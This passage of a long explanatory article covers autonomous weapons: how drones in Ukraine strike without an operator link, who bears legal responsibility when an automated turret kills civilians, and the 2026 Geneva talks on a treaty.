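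Fedorov gives the last of these reasons for Ukraine too. He told the Times that robots and drones should fight wherever possible so that soldiers come home alive. *Роботизація фронту і впровадження ШІ* (Данищук, 2026) summarises his plan in three stages. Robots and sensors first replace the troops at the front, operators then steer drones from a safe distance, and fully autonomous systems come last. Remote control already protects operators in the second stage, so jamming is a better argument than their safety for moving to the third.

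Armies have alternatives to autonomy when the enemy jams their radio links. Both armies also fly drones that trail an optical fibre, which carries commands and video without radio. The fibre limits the range and can snag or break, but a person can watch until impact. Forces can also send a drone with no operator link to attack a fixed military target, such as an ammunition depot, so that the software doesn't choose what to hit. Both methods rule out some attacks that an autonomous drone could attempt. An army that is losing people every day will be reluctant to accept those limits, especially if it thinks the enemy won't accept them.

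### What goes with the link

A pilot with a working video link could have looked at the petrol station before the explosion. This would not have protected anyone from a pilot who meant to kill civilians, and the Kabul strike cell killed a family despite having excellent video. But without a link, nobody can check the target after launch, and any information the operator has about who is there dates from launch or earlier. If a drone flies for 15 minutes and one car pulls into the station every three minutes, five cars will arrive after the last moment when anyone could have changed the decision.

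Without a link, the operator also cannot call off the attack after learning that the station is full of people, even if the laws of war require it. Engineers could program a drone to abort when its camera detects a person, although the purpose of the reported trial near Bakhmut was to attack people. An abort program would also transfer the decision to the same kind of software, and it would need a very low miss rate for people in cars, under roofs or behind walls.

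The third loss, which becomes apparent only afterwards, is the record of what the drone saw. Investigators of the Kabul strike and the Vincennes shootdown could compare what the crews had believed with video or recorded data. A drone that transmits nothing leaves its own side no such record, and the explosion may destroy whatever it stored. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says it becomes impossible to verify what drones on jammed missions saw or targeted, which slightly overstates the problem, because a drone can fail to explode or its memory can survive. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the code only because nobody had encrypted it. They learned which objects the software could recognise, but neither Meduza nor The Insider reports that they recovered pictures from the fatal drone's last seconds. Those pictures might show whether it flew into the wall by accident or mistook something there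 for a tank.

Ukraine has the wreckage, so the Russian units that launched the drones cannot use it to count how many hit a tank, a wall or a house, or to correct the software's mistakes. They could send piloted drones afterwards, as Kokhanovskyy's company did, but those would show the damage and not what the software took the target to be. Neither side can therefore calculate a false-alarm probability from combat. Russia also has a good military reason to encrypt the next version, to keep its methods from the enemy, but encryption would remove the best evidence about future deaths.

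### Developments up to December

More evidence has since appeared that Russia is working on such weapons, but none has appeared about who ordered the July strike. In September, Anthropic said it had stopped a Russian group from using its Claude models to develop a fully autonomous swarm of small attack drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). Nothing published links the group to the Molniya that hit the petrol station.

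On 2 December Russian forces struck Kyiv with drones that had an autonomous guidance system. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that Russia began developing this technology in 2023 and that some of its designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. "Autonomous guidance" may mean only that the drones navigated without satellites, so the Kyiv attack may not be a second case of software choosing the target. Russia has also begun sending jet-powered drones in daylight, when they are less effective. Analysts cited by Kryzhanivska think it does this to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

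## Who answers for a machine's mistake: the laws of war and the Geneva talks

The drone sent to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had no link to an operator, and no evidence has emerged of who sent it. Even if investigators identified those people, a court might not convict anyone, because most war crimes require proof of what a person intended or knew. An imagined shooting in which every fact is known makes it easier to see who is legally responsible and the limits of that responsibility.

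Three armoured vehicles halt at a junction at dusk. The first has a turret whose software scores approaching cars from 0 to 1. The turret fires at any car that scores above 0.8 unless the operator presses a stop button within six seconds. A family of four approaches in a car that sags at the back under the gas cylinders and luggage in its boot, and the software scores it 0.91. The operator, a corporal who is also working the radio, sees a red box labelled "car bomb" and doesn't press the button. The turret fires and kills all four. The captain had chosen this automatic mode that morning after a warning about car bombs. The previous week, the colonel commanding the battalion had received two reports that the turret had marked heavily loaded cars as bombs.

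### The operator

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), most crimes require intent and knowledge. A person intends a death if he means to cause it or knows it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have read as virtual certainty. The closest war crime is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Prosecutors would have to prove that the corporal knew the people in the car were civilians, or was virtually certain of it, but he thought they were bombers. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the required intent or knowledge, even if the mistake was unreasonable. A careless but sincere operator is therefore not guilty of this crime. The corporal could also argue that he never attacked anyone, since the turret fired and he only failed to stop it.

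Other courts can convict on less. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. An American court martial can convict a soldier of negligent homicide, which requires only a lack of ordinary care. Either rule might apply to a corporal who knew that most alarms were false and let the turret fire anyway, but neither is likely to apply to one who had six seconds to decide while a radio call needed answering, and whose instructors had told him to trust the software.

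### The commanders

A commander can be guilty of crimes that his troops commit. Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires proof that he had effective control over them, that he knew or should have known of the crimes, and that he failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, and the two reports about loaded cars might well meet it. But the rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. The corporal has not committed one, and the turret can't because a crime requires a state of mind, so the colonel is not liable under Article 28.

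Prosecutors could instead charge the captain over his own choice of the automatic mode. Suppose the turret performs like the imaginary detector on the road where one car in 10,000 holds a bomb, so that more than 99% of its alarms are false. A captain who knew this would be close to certain that the turret would kill civilians. He would reply that he had directed the attack at bombers, and no international court has settled whether knowing an error rate amounts to intending to attack the people it will kill. Basing guilt on that knowledge would also have the unwelcome effect of giving a captain who never asks for the false-alarm rate a better defence than one who does.

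Castellanos-Jankiewicz expects that a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it will probably not face prosecution. Whether that applies to the colonel depends largely on what counts as unforeseeable. Nobody could have predicted which family it would be, but after two reports he could foresee that the turret would fire at somebody's loaded car. The laws of war already require him to do everything feasible to verify targets. Failing to do so breaches those laws but is not, by itself, a crime that the ICC can try. The most likely sanction is therefore a reprimand or the loss of his command.

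### The state

A state can be held responsible without proof that a soldier is guilty. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Soldiers' conduct is easy to attribute because soldiers are organs of the state, and Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. A government therefore could not avoid responsibility by blaming the turret. In March 2026, the experts' draft in Geneva likewise recognised that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), an alliance of campaign groups.

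Proving a breach is harder. If the army tested the turret well, restricted its use and had no warning of the problem, it may have taken every feasible precaution and still killed four people. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake of this kind breaks the rule against attacking civilians. In the imagined case, the army did not act on two reports, which makes it much easier to show that it breached its duty to take precautions.

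The family's relatives would still struggle to find a court. Under international law, the claim generally belongs to their government, which may depend on the army that killed the family. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012 it ruled that states are immune from suits in foreign courts over what their armed forces did in war. American law also bars claims against the government that arise abroad or from combat in wartime. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, but the two governments settled in 1996, before the judges ruled on the mistake.

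### The manufacturer

Product liability doesn't always require proof that a company was careless, but the relatives would still have to show that the turret was defective and that the defect caused the deaths. A wrong classification alone wouldn't prove a defect. If the company promised a false-alarm probability of 2% and the turret achieved it, the turret worked as sold. The relatives would have a better case if the company had trained the software only on lightly loaded cars when it could easily have included others.

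American courts give military suppliers two further protections. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned because the escape hatch of his crashed helicopter opened outwards, against the water. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company that had told the army about loaded cars would probably meet these conditions, and the blame would then pass to the army, which the relatives can't sue.

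The second protection comes from the Vincennes case. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. The judges reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of care to people the military attacks, even by mistake. Relatives of a family killed by an American turret abroad would face the same obstacle, even if the software was badly flawed.

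### Reviews before use and records afterwards

All four routes can fail after a death, so checks before a weapon enters service matter more. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States conduct these reviews themselves and do not have to publish the results. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own rules and also has a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons.

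The duty to review weapons is also contested in Geneva. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected to draft wording that separated legal reviews from states' "legal obligations", because many states already have a duty to conduct such reviews. A United Nations transcript shows that Turkey, which has not joined the Protocol either, put on record that each state would review weapons according to its own obligations.

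A reviewer can ask whether troops can direct the turret at a particular military target and limit its effects. The answer depends on the road, so a useful review has to specify where, against what and in which mode troops may use the weapon. Those limits also help assign responsibility later. If the reviewers approved automatic mode only for roads closed to civilians, the captain can't cite their approval for using it on an open road. But they are partly at fault if they approved it for any road based on a trial with empty cars.

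An investigator would need several kinds of record to tell these cases apart.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Video and sensor data from before the shot | Whether anything visible should have raised doubt, such as children in the car |
| The score, the threshold and who set it | Whether the turret worked as designed, and who chose how many false alarms to accept |
| The operator's screen, radio traffic and button presses, with times | What the corporal could have noticed in six seconds |
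| Orders and settings from that morning | Who chose automatic mode, and on what information |
| Test results and the legal review | Whether the army used the turret outside the conditions it had approved |
| Earlier alarms, including those that operators stopped | Whether the officers should have known about loaded cars |
| A sealed copy of the software | Whether the same images produce the same score again |

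Investigators could run the sealed copy of the software again on edited images, with the sagging axle corrected or the gas cylinders removed, to find out what raised the score above 0.8. A human gunner can only try to remember why the car looked dangerous. But the army and the company would hold all of these records and could keep them secret. After the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq, the American military could not establish whether AI had helped to choose the target.

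### Does a gap open?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. The makers and users of a machine that learns may be unable to do either, because its behaviour comes to depend on rules that no person wrote. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly answer for some of what they do.

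Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmers can say they warned the army of the weapon's limits, the commander can say he could not predict what it would do, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow holds that fighting justly requires someone who can answer for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, add that having no one to hold accountable creates a "moral buffer" between people and the killing.

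Sparrow's argument doesn't fit the imagined turret well. The turret's software doesn't learn in the field, and officers knew it had trouble with loaded cars, so they had enough knowledge and control to prevent the deaths. The argument would be stronger if the software had misread a reflection on the windscreen that no reasonable test would have included. Sparrow was also writing about future machines with far more autonomy than a turret that uses a score and a threshold.

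Michael Schmitt, a law professor and former US Air Force lawyer, replied to such critics in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He argues that the person who decides how to program the weapon and when to send it out remains responsible even if nobody controlled the particular shot. For the turret, that means the captain and the colonel, who had duties to verify the target and take precautions. An inquiry can examine whether they met those duties. If it finds that both officers acted reasonably, Schmitt's approach has identified who had to answer for the deaths, but nobody is punished for them.

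Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worried about the opposite outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human gets the blame, even with little control over what happened, and the system's reputation survives. The log of the imagined shooting would make it easy to blame the corporal, because it would show that he had a stop button and six seconds to press it. One fair test would be to give ten other trained operators the same radio traffic and picture. If nine of them let the turret fire, the fault lies mainly in the design and the captain's orders.

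Both outcomes have occurred in past military cases. An Army board recommended reprimanding the Patriot officer whose order led to the F/A-18's loss, although the automatic mode had turned that order into permission to fire. But investigators cleared most of the soldiers who shot Iraqi drivers, and the inspector general found no crime in the Kabul case. The Patriot killed an American pilot, which may have made it harder to clear everyone involved. These few cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that whether the corporal is punished could depend on whom the turret killed.

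Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, argued in *War Torts* (2016) that a state should pay for serious violations of the laws of war by its autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone was at fault. The relatives would then not need to prove what the captain knew. Space law has a precedent in a 1972 convention, which makes a state absolutely liable for damage done on the ground by a space object it launches. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris there in 1978.

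Their compensation would depend on how much states agreed to pay. The United States paid more than $200,000 for each victim in the Flight 655 settlement but offered the Hassan children in Tal Afar $2,500 for each parent. At the higher rate, the imagined shooting would cost over $800,000. A rich army could afford that and might treat it as a running cost. Because each false alarm that killed somebody would appear in a budget, the payments would still push commanders to count false alarms, which armies have rarely done.

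If liability covers only autonomous weapons, a state could avoid it by giving a human a nominal role. If the corporal had to tap "accept" within six seconds instead of pressing "stop", the turret would no longer be autonomous. The family would still have been killed, and the corporal would be easier to blame. Crootof later proposed that states should pay for civilian harm in war more generally, which removes the incentive to add a nominal human. It would also cost far more, and the states that cause most of the harm would have the strongest reason to refuse.

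Honest human error already leaves much of the same gap in accountability. If a frightened gunner had fired instead of the turret, the relatives would fare no better before the criminal court or the foreign judge, or under the immunity rules. Machines change the problem in two ways. An excused gunner at least looked at the car and formed a belief about it, which he can explain and regret, but perhaps nobody did so when the turret fired. Also, every turret with the same software will misjudge loaded cars in the same way, whereas a gunner's mistake is his own. The total number of deaths is therefore more predictable, which is a better reason to hold the state liable for them than for one soldier's panic.

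### The experts' draft

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, telling a meeting that the group had spent 30 days in formal sessions over three years. The elements are not law, and the experts' mandate left open whether they would become law.

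The definition would cover the imagined turret. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), an earlier draft, describes a system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters. On the last day, In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It excludes attacks on a specific group that people have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, but still covers a weapon that chooses within a class of targets, such as "car bombs".

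The hardest issue was human control. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate after the chair changed "human judgement and control" in the draft to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase might suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Greece preferred the old phrase but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Panama said human control was needed to determine who would be legally responsible for a violation.

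Ireland wanted people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore objected that this would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. A tank's interceptor has the same problem. The ICRC took a middle position, saying that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon but does require people to control its effects in each attack, which they can do by limiting the types of target, the area and the time. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" might make these safeguards optional. Canada said the measures should depend on context and were not cumulative obligations.

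A captain who limits the turret's automatic mode to one road for an hour controls its effects only if he knows who uses that road. If the wording lets him choose which limits to apply, he could comply with it and still leave the turret covering a junction full of families.

The text grew weaker in the last days of the talks. In den Bosch removed a paragraph because some states thought the word "shall" implied a treaty, as a United Nations transcript records, and Austria regretted the loss of its provisions on manufacturing. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats then spent nearly 15 hours revising the text. They removed a requirement that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, another on ethical considerations, and a third that people review targets identified by AI. The human review requirement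 would have mattered most to the family in the car, provided that reviewers did more than glance at the target for six seconds. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that the text assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these systems.

### What the Red Cross wants

The ICRC supported the July version of the draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted two more rules. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, because they may fail to recognise civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

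The second rule would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target only while it is carrying troops, and a weapon might not detect when that changes. The same reasoning applies to car bombs, which are cars put to military use. Under this rule, the army could keep its rocket interceptor but could not let the turret fire at cars by itself. The drawback is that soldiers would still have to judge approaching cars, with the errors and dangers they faced in Iraq.

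In August the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for urgent negotiations on a binding agreement. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Guterres' warning that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans autonomously. If the manufacturer's account of the test near Bakhmut is true, a machine had already targeted humans autonomously two years earlier.

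### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Løvold (2026) traces how the wording changed in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for a newsletter that favours a treaty, but his account of the outcome matches others.

| Time | Proposed task for 2027 onwards |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
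| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference ended before dawn on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reports that the experts will instead have two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will then decide, again by consensus, whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

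The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Its delegate had told the September meeting that he saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. He said human control was important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose its own form of it. If the Ukrainian findings about the Zaporizhzhia drone are right, Russian forces either ignored that principle or think that programming a destination before launch is enough human control.

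Russia is right that existing law applies to the imagined shooting, since the army had to verify the target and presume that the car was civilian. But those rules don't settle how much software checking is enough, or whether an army may leave the final check to a busy corporal. Russia's position would let each army, including the one that fired, decide these questions for itself.

Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Ireland, Belgium and Austria campaigned hardest for a binding protocol. Austria had argued in September that another round of discussion without a clear aim would solve none of the outstanding issues. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, which Jurist says includes states that were only open to negotiating. That is still about three-quarters of the convention's membership.

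Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the new mandate a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's (2026) *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC regretted the failure to agree a negotiating mandate. Both reactions are understandable, because the experts now have an instrument to produce, but Russia or the United States can still stop it from becoming binding.

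A binding rule would help the imagined family mainly by making it easier to hold the state responsible. At present, their government has to show that the army failed to take feasible precautions. If a treaty forbade autonomous fire at cars, the shot itself would breach it, and the army could not excuse the shot as a reasonable mistake. The limits on courts would remain, but the argument over fault would be much shorter. A voluntary framework would give the relatives no such claim, although armies might write its limits into their own orders and punish officers who ignored them.

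Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. The convention's last ban on a weapon, blinding lasers, dates from 1995. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) repeats the Guardian's statement that the CCW has produced no new weapons law in 30 years, but this omits a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions negotiated those treaties elsewhere, in 1997 and 2008. Another possible forum is the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to start a process. Russia says that moving the talks would be counterproductive.

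The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those earlier treaties, and in 2025 five of Russia's European neighbours gave notice that they were leaving the landmine ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia did not join would not bind the forces that attacked Zaporizhzhia, but it would bind the armies of the states that joined, and those states could refuse to buy a turret that fires at cars by itself.
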